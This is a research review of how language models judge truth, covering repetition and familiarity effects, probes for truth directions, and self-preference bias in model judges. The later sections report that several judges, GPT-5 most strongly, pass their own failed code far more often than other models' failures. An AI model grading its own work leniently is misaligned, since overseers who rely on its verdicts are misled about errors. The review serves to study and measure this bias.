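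A prompt also tells a model what kind of text to produce. Bouleimen and colleagues' prompt asked the model to behave like a social media user, and a good imitation might include a tendency to believe repeated claims. They were looking for models that imitate people in this way, to simulate how misinformation spreads. Their result may therefore reflect how well Gemma plays a credulous person more than how it would check a claim for someone who wanted the facts. Repetition can also act as a hint, because someone who puts the same sentence into a prompt five times may want the model to take it seriously, and developers train assistants to pick up on what users want.

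The model's own earlier behaviour might also affect its ratings. In a sample conversation from Bouleimen and colleagues, a model twice reshares a tweet about women who see extra colours, then rates the claim 5, "possibly true". The model may be giving a rating consistent with its decision to reshare. People also try to be consistent, but the model has a complete transcript of its earlier choices in its context.

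Griffin and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for either experiment. A model's internal activity might differ when it processes a statement it has already seen, and this might make it more likely to answer "true". This would be the closest equivalent to fluency. Alternatively, the training text might contain many cases of people calling often-repeated claims true, and the model might reproduce that pattern without any internal signal resembling ease. Both explanations predict higher ratings, so researchers cannot distinguish between them using ratings alone.

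Bouleimen and colleagues had the model rate only the tweet it had seen five times and claims it had never seen. Ratings of the tweets that appeared only once would have shown whether repetition mattered or whether a single earlier appearance was enough. Telling the model that a program had chosen the repeated tweet at random would also have removed the repetition's value as evidence.

Experiments that add arguments to the repetition give different results again. Bouleimen and colleagues cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who found a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, although the much smaller GPT-5-nano had not responded to repetition alone. They also cite Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), who found that repeatedly giving models false information quickly lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13b but had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

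### Familiarity from training

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model holds to a true statement more firmly when the text around it is familiar. They gave 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Each model first judged true statements alone, choosing between "true", "false" and "neither true nor false". It then judged the same statements after reading 100 others that described nothing real but were treated as true.

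Some of these 100 statements came from well-known fiction that was probably in the models' training data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a children's cartoon. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". To check that the fictional statements were more familiar, Dies and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the last part of a statement, such as the name of the country. On average, true statements had the highest probability, followed by false ones, fictional ones and then those with invented names. The invented names had letter patterns similar to real or fictional names, so odd spelling is unlikely to explain the difference.

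The main measure was the retraction rate, the share of true statements that a model accepted on their own but no longer called true after the added text. For cities, the median rate across models was 27% after fictional statements and just over 50% after invented ones. For definitions, it was 34% after fictional statements and either 49% or 67% after invented ones, depending on which letter patterns the names followed. The difference between fictional and invented statements was smaller for drugs.

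The models' verdicts were therefore more stable in familiar contexts, but the experiment did not vary the familiarity of the claims being judged. A high retraction rate also need not mean that a model lost confidence in a fact, because "neither true nor false" counted as a retraction. After 100 sentences about places that do not exist, a model might well give that answer because it seems to fit the task. Sentences about cartoon cities would be less likely to prompt it, since the model can recognise those cities as fiction and keep them separate from real geography.

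Dies and colleagues also looked at which true statements the models stopped treating as true. For 15 of the 21 models, these included statements about rare concepts such as ptomaine and nard, and for 12 models they often included statements with technical terms. Another language model drafted these descriptions, and the researchers treat them as exploratory, but they suggest that models more easily stop treating a fact as true when it appeared less often in their training data.

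*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used perplexity to measure how familiar the judged statement itself was. The researchers altered the form of statements to make them less familiar, then measured how well they could still separate true from false. In one method, they used probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). In the other, they asked the model directly and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods got worse as perplexity rose, and the probes showed the same decline on three sets of exam-style and trivia questions. The main findings held when the researchers replaced perplexity with counts of how often short word sequences occur.

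This is a loss of discrimination, which AUROC measures, and it differs from a preference for familiar claims. A model might give similar middling ratings to true and false statements in strange wording without rating familiar falsehoods too highly. To demonstrate an illusion of truth, researchers would have to show that familiar wording raises the ratings of false statements too.

### Truth and likelihood inside the model

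If a model's internal signal for truth were actually a signal for likely text, it would mark predictable falsehoods as true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this on the Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. They looked for a truth direction, a line through the space of possible activations with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

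Simple statements cannot separate truth from likelihood, because true ones are usually also more likely. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, truth correlated with log-probability at 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and at 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Adding "not" reverses the relationship, giving correlations of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false.

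Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 texts that made no factual claims. Each ended with either the token a model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth, so a probe trained to separate the endings learned about likelihood and not truth. This probe did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other sets, particularly those where true statements were less likely than false ones. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the translations correctly in the two larger models, even though comparing numbers has little in common with translation. The models evidently represented something about truth that likelihood does not capture.

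That does not mean likelihood has no influence on a model's verdict. In another experiment, the researchers changed the activations while the model was deciding whether a translation was true. They took the average activation for likely endings, subtracted the average for unlikely ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations of false statements. They scored the result as

effect = (changed verdict − usual verdict on false statements) / (usual verdict on true statements − usual verdict on false statements)

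where the verdict is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the likelihood direction scored 0.68 at making false statements look true, and a truth direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.81. At making true statements look false, they scored 0.27 and 0.95 respectively. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why the likelihood direction worked as well as it did. They tested only plain translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. Testing negated statements, where the two conflict, would have shown whether making a statement look likely also makes it look true.

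More recent work has found that truth directions are less general than early results suggested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. Their main results come from the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain city statements worked almost perfectly on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

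A probe on an early layer that rates "Paris is not in France" as true is probably responding to the close association between Paris and France. A probe that tracked likelihood would make the same mistake. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with log-probability, so they cannot say whether the early signal is likelihood or only behaves like it. They think that, at that depth, the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore be detecting something more superficial if it reads too early a layer.

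Probes from layer 25, much deeper in the model, failed in other ways. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct, rather than just showing it the statement as earlier work had, changed the probe's direction almost completely. These failures make it doubtful that the model has one truth signal for all purposes, though they do not show that it was relying on likelihood instead.

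In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) controlled for predictability more directly. They started from a set of true and false statements by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in which many falsehoods were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could do well on those by detecting implausible text. Servedio and colleagues chose new false statements whose perplexity for the model was at most about 10% higher than that of the true version, and often lower. They also dropped facts with high perplexity, since the model might not have learned them.

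With Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on the original statements correctly classified 83% of statements of the same kind and 74% of the matched ones, where guessing would give 50%. For OPT-6.7b, an older model, the best results were 71% and 65%. Plausibility may have helped with the original statements, but the probes still separated true statements from false ones when perplexity was of little use.

Probes did much worse on answers the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times, kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. New probes trained on these answers averaged between 55% and 60%. The two models were small and old, the questions were hard for them, and a larger model might do better. But a model that grades its own work faces the same difficulty, because both its right and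 wrong answers are text it was likely to produce.

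## The finding that model judges favour predictable text

The synonym experiment left open whether judges respond to authorship or to predictability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024, revised 2025), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that judges respond to predictability rather than authorship. They measured how much eight judges favoured their own answers, then compared the judges' choices with the perplexity of the answers. All eight models are now obsolete, but researchers are still testing the explanation.

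### Measuring self-preference

The answers came from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations. Each contains a user's question, answers from two different models, and a human verdict that one answer is better or that they tie. Eight of the models that wrote answers also served as judges. They were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Koala, oasst-pythia, dolly, stablelm and two sizes of Vicuna.

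The judge read the question and the two answers, labelled A and B, wrote an explanation and then gave its verdict as a letter. Wataoka and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the two letters at the point where the verdict was due, and turned them into a score:

score of A = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or last, so the researchers showed every judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores. They left out replies that did not give a verdict in the required format.

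Their definition of bias comes from research on fair classifiers. Under a standard called equal opportunity, a hiring program is fair if it accepts qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. That rate is the program's recall, the share of deserving cases that it picks out. Here the deserving answer is the one the human preferred, and the two groups are answers by the judge and answers by other models:

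bias = P(judge picks the human's choice | judge wrote it) − P(judge picks the human's choice | other model wrote it)

A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that always picks its own answer scores 1. A negative score means the judge undervalues its own answers.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer in 1,852 of them, a recall of 0.945. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer in only 118, a recall of 0.425. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also favoured their own answers, while the other five scored fairly close to zero, with three slightly below.

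In one of the disputed pairs, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a list, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo gave only a list. Each model preferred its own answer, and the human preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

### How answer quality affects the measure

A difference in recall can appear without any favouritism if one model's answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, whoever wrote it, and make their mistakes independently. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 820 pairs, and the judge agrees in 730 of them, or 89%. People prefer the other answer in 180 pairs, and the judge agrees in 90, or 50%. The measured bias is 0.39, although the judge treats all answers alike. The gap arises because half of those 180 human verdicts are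 mistakes, and the judge usually disagrees with the mistaken ones.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that had a winner, so the figure of 0.520 probably overstates its favouritism, perhaps by a lot. The same arithmetic gives negative scores to models whose answers usually lose, which may be why three of the weaker models seemed to undervalue their own answers. However, quality does not explain the whole ranking, since GPT-3.5-Turbo had a lower bias than Vicuna-13b despite generally being the stronger model.

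Awuni and colleagues found this problem in a similar score, which compared how much a judge supported its own model family with how much it supported the others. Across four families, the score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. They then compared judges on the same answers, checking whether Qwen's answers, for example, got more support from a Qwen judge than from the other three. The correlation with quality fell to −0.24, but each family still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge. A similar check on GPT-4 would compare its verdicts on its own answers with another judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

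Roytburg and colleagues also list Wataoka and colleagues' approach among those that cannot separate self-preference from bad judging on hard questions.

### Comparing choices with perplexity

To find out why judges favoured their own answers, Wataoka and colleagues computed each answer's perplexity for the judge, given the question. They sorted pairs of answers, A and B, into bins by their difference in perplexity. In each bin they counted how often the judge chose A and how often people did.

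The human choices matter because predictable answers may be better. Suppose that in the bin where A is much more predictable, people choose A 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time. If the human rate reflects quality, the 20-point difference is the judge's excess preference for predictable text.

The analysis covered only the six open judges because OpenAI's two models did not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Four of the six (the two Vicunas, Koala and oasst-pythia) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Stablelm showed no clear tendency, and the paper describes dolly's result inconsistently.

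The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from the rest. If a judge recognised and favoured its own answers, they should have won more often than equally predictable answers by other models. For every judge except dolly and stablelm, the two kinds of answer won at similar rates. Each judge's own answers were also more predictable to it, on average, than other models' answers.

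Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. On this account, a judge's own answer wins because it is predictable, and an equally predictable answer from another source would win as often. They suggest this happens because training lowers a model's perplexity on the text it learns from, so high-perplexity text tends to be a kind the model has rarely seen in training and may not understand well.

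They also tested several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which were more capable than the six open judges. Chatbot Arena contained no answers by these models, so the test could not measure self-preference. But the Llama models' choices depended more on perplexity than people's choices did.

### Weak points in the inference

GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, is missing from the perplexity analysis. Wataoka and colleagues noticed that it doesn't fit their account well, since its knowledge covered more subjects than that of the other judges and less text should have been unfamiliar to it. Its disputed verdicts mostly concerned style, as with the blue items, and rarely clear factual errors. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may favour answers that follow its own policies, such as stating its limitations first. Such answers may well be predictable to GPT-4, but a judge that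 applied a policy would favour them even if they were not.

Oasst-pythia poses a different problem. It favoured predictable answers more than people did, and it found its own answers more predictable than other models' answers. If these two tendencies fully explained self-preference, its bias should have been positive, but it was slightly negative. This could be because answer quality also affects the measure, but then the measure is a poor guide to which judges have a self-preference that needs explaining.

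Dolly and stablelm are less of a problem because both were weak models, and a judge that can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones may not respond consistently to anything. Their results still mean that the conclusion applies only to some judges.

Similar win rates for a judge's own answers and other models' answers do not prove that authorship has no effect. The judge's own answers appear in only a fraction of the pairs, and dividing those pairs among bins leaves even fewer in each, so a modest effect could go unnoticed.

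Perplexity also varies with features that a judge might favour for other reasons. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, that repeated passages lower it, and that punctuation can change it considerably. In an extreme case from Nik Khah and Bahreini's *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a model's one-word story, "Silence", had a perplexity of about 490 when scored without the writing prompt, because the scoring model had no context from which to predict the word.

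Wataoka and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by including the question when they computed perplexity. But they did not match answers on length or style, and model judges are known to favour longer answers. If longer answers were also more predictable, a judge that favoured only length would appear to favour predictability. Comparing the judge with people removes this confound only if people favour length as much as the judge does.

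The obvious remedy, changing predictability while keeping everything else the same, is difficult. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to use one model, Zephyr, to produce pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but were similar in length and quality. Asking the model for an improbable story made no clear difference. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 roughly doubled perplexity, but the stories became less coherent. In one, a statement that a river had not existed for centuries was followed by a question about how it could be missing from a map. In a blind reading of four pairs, the two researchers gave the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 and gave all the ordinary ones 5.

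They also paired ordinary stories that differed in predictability. The difference was much smaller, about 19% in perplexity, and in the four pairs they read, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2. Across all eight pairs, the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six. They never showed the pairs to a judge, because a judge that chose the predictable stories might have been right. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to establish how predictability relates to quality, but the attempt shows why a correlation with perplexity is harder to interpret than the result of the synonym experiment.

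### The same pattern in news summaries

Some months before Wataoka and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reported a similar tendency in a different task. GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles. Experts had already rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency (here meaning the quality of individual sentences) and relevance. The dataset is older than GPT-4, so GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries.

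Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by rating and averaged the perplexity within each group. The table compares summaries rated 2 with those rated 5, the top rating.

| Quality rated | GPT-4: perplexity at 2 and at 5 | GPT-4: drop | Experts: perplexity at 2 and at 5 | Experts: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15, 5.34 | 2.81 | 6.80, 6.36 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 7.53, 5.51 | 2.02 | 7.14, 6.26 | 0.88 |
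| Consistency | 7.61, 6.06 | 1.55 | 7.42, 6.43 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 7.45, 6.01 | 1.44 | 7.71, 6.39 | 1.32 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, so part of GPT-4's preference for them may be sound judgment. The gap between GPT-4's preference and the experts' was largest for coherence and very small for fluency. Well-formed sentences are probably easier to predict, so low perplexity is a reasonable sign of fluency, and both sets of fluency ratings followed it to a similar degree. For coherence, the experts' ratings varied only slightly with perplexity, but GPT-4's followed it closely.

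GPT-4 rated consistency more harshly than the experts did, so its top ratings went to a more select group of summaries. This could explain part of the difference on consistency. Harshness would not explain the difference on coherence, where the summaries GPT-4 rated 2 were also less predictable than those the experts rated 2. GPT-4's repeated ratings agreed with one another less than the experts' ratings did (0.587 against 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement), but such noise would normally weaken a link with perplexity, so it does not explain the differences either.

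GPT-4's ratings even varied with the perplexity of the article. Summaries that it rated 2 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 8.32, and those it rated 5 came from articles with an average of 6.51. The corresponding averages for the experts' ratings were almost identical, at 7.67 and 7.63. The article's wording should not affect whether the summary is coherent. However, a predictable article probably tends to produce a predictable summary, so this may be the same tendency to favour predictable summaries.

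Stureborg and colleagues called the tendency familiarity bias, after Zajonc's work on mere exposure. Their result only partly fills the gap that GPT-4 left in the later paper, because they could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities either and computed perplexity with the older text-davinci-003 instead. It therefore shows that GPT-4 favoured text with low perplexity under a related model, which could be plain, conventional prose that most models would predict easily. In the same period, other researchers found a comparable bias using a likelihood score computed from the judge itself, and used the score to correct the bias.

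### Mixed results from later judges

Several later studies also found that judges rate predictable text higher. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge's ratings fell as its own perplexity rose on all 11 subjective qualities tested, including originality and novelty, where one might expect surprising text to do better. The regression by Awuni and colleagues, described earlier, is consistent with this. The link is often weak, though. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which leaves most of the variation in preference unexplained.

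It is less clear whether predictability explains self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which GPT-4 and four other models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But judges chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general appeal and each judge's general preference for model-written text (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

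That agrees with Wataoka and colleagues' finding that authorship adds little. It fits less well with their explanation, which implies that a judge should favour its own text because that text should be the most predictable to it. However, Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, and one another's prose may have been almost as predictable to the five models as their own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue against familiarity as an explanation because newer judges showed no overall preference for their own selections from a fixed list of story elements. But they did not measure perplexity either, and the fixed list removed each model's own wording. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured perplexity and found that, among the quarter of outputs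 most predictable to each judge, judges passed their own faulty code 1.48 times as often as faulty code by unrelated models. The ratio was close to 1 for medical answers (1.03) and instruction following (0.94). Predictability may therefore explain much of the self-preference in those two tasks, but leave a good deal of it unexplained in code.

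## Judges grading their own answers where correctness can be checked

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, and human verdicts can't always show whether it is, because people make mistakes too. For some tasks, though, a program can check the answer. It can look for commas in a text that should have none, or run code and compare the output with the correct one. Pombal and colleagues used such tasks to compare how often judges approve their own mistakes with how often they approve other models' mistakes.

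### Passing an answer that failed

Twelve models answered the same prompts and then graded all the answers, including their own. The models came from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B. Each time, the judge saw one answer and one criterion and decided whether the answer met it.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests, and Pombal and colleagues treated each of the 5,685 tests they used as one criterion. The third benchmark, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with human-written criteria, some about matters like tone. No program can check those, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference.

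They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and computed

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 200 criteria and it wrongly passes 24 of them, or 12%. If it wrongly passes 8% of unrelated models' failures on average, its ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone, passing 60% of failures whoever wrote the answer, has a ratio of 1. Other models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated. A separate family ratio uses the rate at which the judge wrongly passes their failures as the numerator.

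The ratio does not show how large the two rates are, since 60% against 40% also gives 1.5. It also cannot rise far above 1 when a judge is very lenient. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures, but it also passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio was 1.03 and could not have exceeded 1.05.

### Results on instructions, code and medical answers

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most only slightly, and the 95% confidence interval excluded 1 for just two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47 (interval 0.48 to 2.53), based on 7 wrongly passed failures out of 32. Self-preference was considerably stronger when the judges compared two answers directly instead of checking one criterion at a time.

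The effect was clearer on code, where ten judges had ratios above 1 and the intervals for eight of them excluded 1. The table shows seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on code | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 128 of 337 (38%) | 2% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 115 of 578 (20%) | 3% | 5.97 |
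| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 532 of 1,849 (29%) | 13% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 253 of 853 (30%) | 17% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 396 of 1,042 (38%) | 22% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1,629 of 2,095 (78%) | 58% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 60 of 953 (6%) | 8% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge. It passed 38% of its own failures, the same share as Claude Haiku, whose ratio is only 1.71. The ratios differ so much because GPT-5 passed only about 2% of other models' failures, which makes its ratio's denominator tiny. Its own code also failed few tests, so the 128 mistakes make up about 2% of its verdicts on its own work. At most, they would raise the share of tests that its code appears to pass from about 94% to 96%. Still, the gap between how often GPT-5 passed its own failures and how often it passed other models' is the widest in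 the table. A developer who relied on GPT-5 to find the remaining bugs in its own code would miss more than a third of the failed tests.

Part of that gap probably exists because models that program better make subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's code with one other model's at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide intervals because each comparison had fewer than 250 tests. These figures are fairer than 20, though two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when grading.

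On the medical answers, six judges had ratios clearly above 1, from 1.03 to 1.54, while the two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than others' (0.71 and 0.80). GPT-5 again had the highest ratio. After adjusting for its general leniency, it scored its own answers about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, which could change the order of closely ranked models. The reference vote probably hides some self-preference because it includes a vote from every judge's family. Leaving out the judge's own family raised GPT-oss-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26.

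More reasoning did not reduce the ratio on IFEval. Even at low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. A more accurate judge passes fewer failed answers overall, so a small remaining bias toward its own can produce a larger ratio.

### Allowing for better answers

Most evaluations have no program to check the answers, so researchers need another way to tell whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as a reference. Their score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which the judge's answer won according to the reference.

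Comparing a judge's choices with a reference can reverse an apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers in 50.0%. These figures suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself, but its answers won 54.5% of comparisons under the reference, so it had underrated them.

Chen and colleagues found much larger scores for small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. The smaller model's score does not necessarily reflect favouritism, because a judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons, random choice would give it a score of 42 (50 minus 8).

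Strong judges, by contrast, are often right to prefer their own answers. In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, where the correct answers are known, DeepSeek-V3 awarded itself 73% of comparisons and deserved 66%. Żatuchin cites *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which found that most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks is warranted. Żatuchin also cites Guey and Bougault (2026), who used a program to check whether answers followed instructions and found no self-preference in four mid-range model families. Their experiment could have missed effects smaller than 13 percentage points.

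Another way to control for differences in quality is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. If the seven other judges put an answer in fifth place on average and the model that wrote it put it third, the bias is two places. The average bias was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

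Differences in answer quality cannot explain this result, because both ranks are for the same answer. But the ranks do not show whether the model or the other judges were right. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it as a doctor and then, as a judge, give a high rank to the answer that recommends it. Other models may disagree for good or bad reasons.

### Predictability and self-recognition

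If predictability fully explained self-preference, a judge would grade its own mistakes no more favorably than equally predictable mistakes by other models. Pombal and colleagues tested this with the nine judges whose weights are public.

As the previous section reported, the ratio in the most predictable quarter of outputs was still 1.48 on code but close to 1 on the other two benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for code is wide (1.10 to 2.61), and the other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable estimate.

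The match is only approximate because a quarter of all outputs covers a range of perplexities. A judge's own outputs may be the most predictable ones in that range, so predictability may explain more of the effect on code than the 1.48 suggests. Length also complicates the result, because the ratio on code rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest.

Self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text, separated the cases more clearly. The researchers asked the same nine judges whether each output was their own, then split the outputs each judge had actually written by whether it recognized them.

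| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge claimed its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, judges were lenient with faulty programs they recognised as their own, but they were stricter with their own faulty programs when they didn't recognise them than with other models' programs. A judge's claim to have written something is partly a guess based on quality, so recognition may not cause the leniency. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models which of two texts they had written and, in a nearly identical prompt, which was better. Depending on the type of text, how often a model preferred its own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised it. Models recognised their own text well when the other text came from a weaker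 author, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

A mistaken belief that a program works may therefore lead a judge both to pass the program and to claim it as its own. That would produce the difference in the table even if authorship had no effect on the verdict. However, quality does not fully explain recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well models would recognise their own text against a rival with an equal rating on a public leaderboard, and the estimates for 21 of 23 models were above chance.

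### Changing the apparent author

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only what the judge is told about the author. Chae and colleagues did this with the story elements described earlier. Ten recent models had each chosen 20 elements from a list of 200, repeating the task 30 times. The judges scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the average gap was 0.003 points.

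In the main experiment, they paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally. They then showed the judge each selection separately, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model", so each label was true half the time. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when the label named the judge as the author, while actual authorship made a difference of only 0.02 points.

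Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, compared with the scores they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "self" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it evidently does more than make judges generous.

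The quality and predictability of the material cannot explain these differences, because each selection was the same under both labels. The experiment does not show how often a judge considers authorship when nobody mentions it. Ansari and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction when they revealed who had written the medical answers, with self-preference weakening slightly, by 0.094 places. The wording of the labels may be responsible. They gave the names of the models, and a judge that has no information about its own name could not tell from "gpt-5.6-sol" that the answer is its own. A name also carries a reputation, which "another language model" does not.

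St. Amand and colleagues trained judges to change which text they identified as their own. After training to pick its own text out of a pair, GPT-oss-20B ranked its own answers to general instructions 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. When GPT-oss-20B was instead trained to claim Qwen's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and when Qwen was trained to claim GPT-oss-120B's text, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

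In two of the three models, preference followed the claimed author. But the effect was largest when the training task looked most like the judging task. The judges may have learned to treat the text as their own, or they may have learned to pick a certain style whenever they are given several texts.

### Familiar style and agreement

Attempts to disguise who wrote an answer show that judges respond to style, but not only to style. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, replacing two words with synonyms reduced both self-recognition and self-preference. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between choosing that answer and claiming to have written it was 0.63.

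Changing the style of code had a similar effect. Another model rewrote the faulty programs of two Llama judges in a different style, and the researchers checked that the new versions gave the same outputs. Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct program over its own faulty one in 23% of cases before the rewrite and 55% after. Accuracy rose or stayed the same in all twelve pairings of a judge and a rival. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in one style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

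Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the rival's correct answer in its own style. The judges recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to shrink further.

This is also a problem for an explanation based on predictability alone. A judge should find its own paraphrase easier to predict than the rival's original wording, so the paraphrase should have helped the correct answer. However, Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, and predictability depends on an answer's content as well as its wording. A wrong answer that the judge would give may still be the more predictable of the two.

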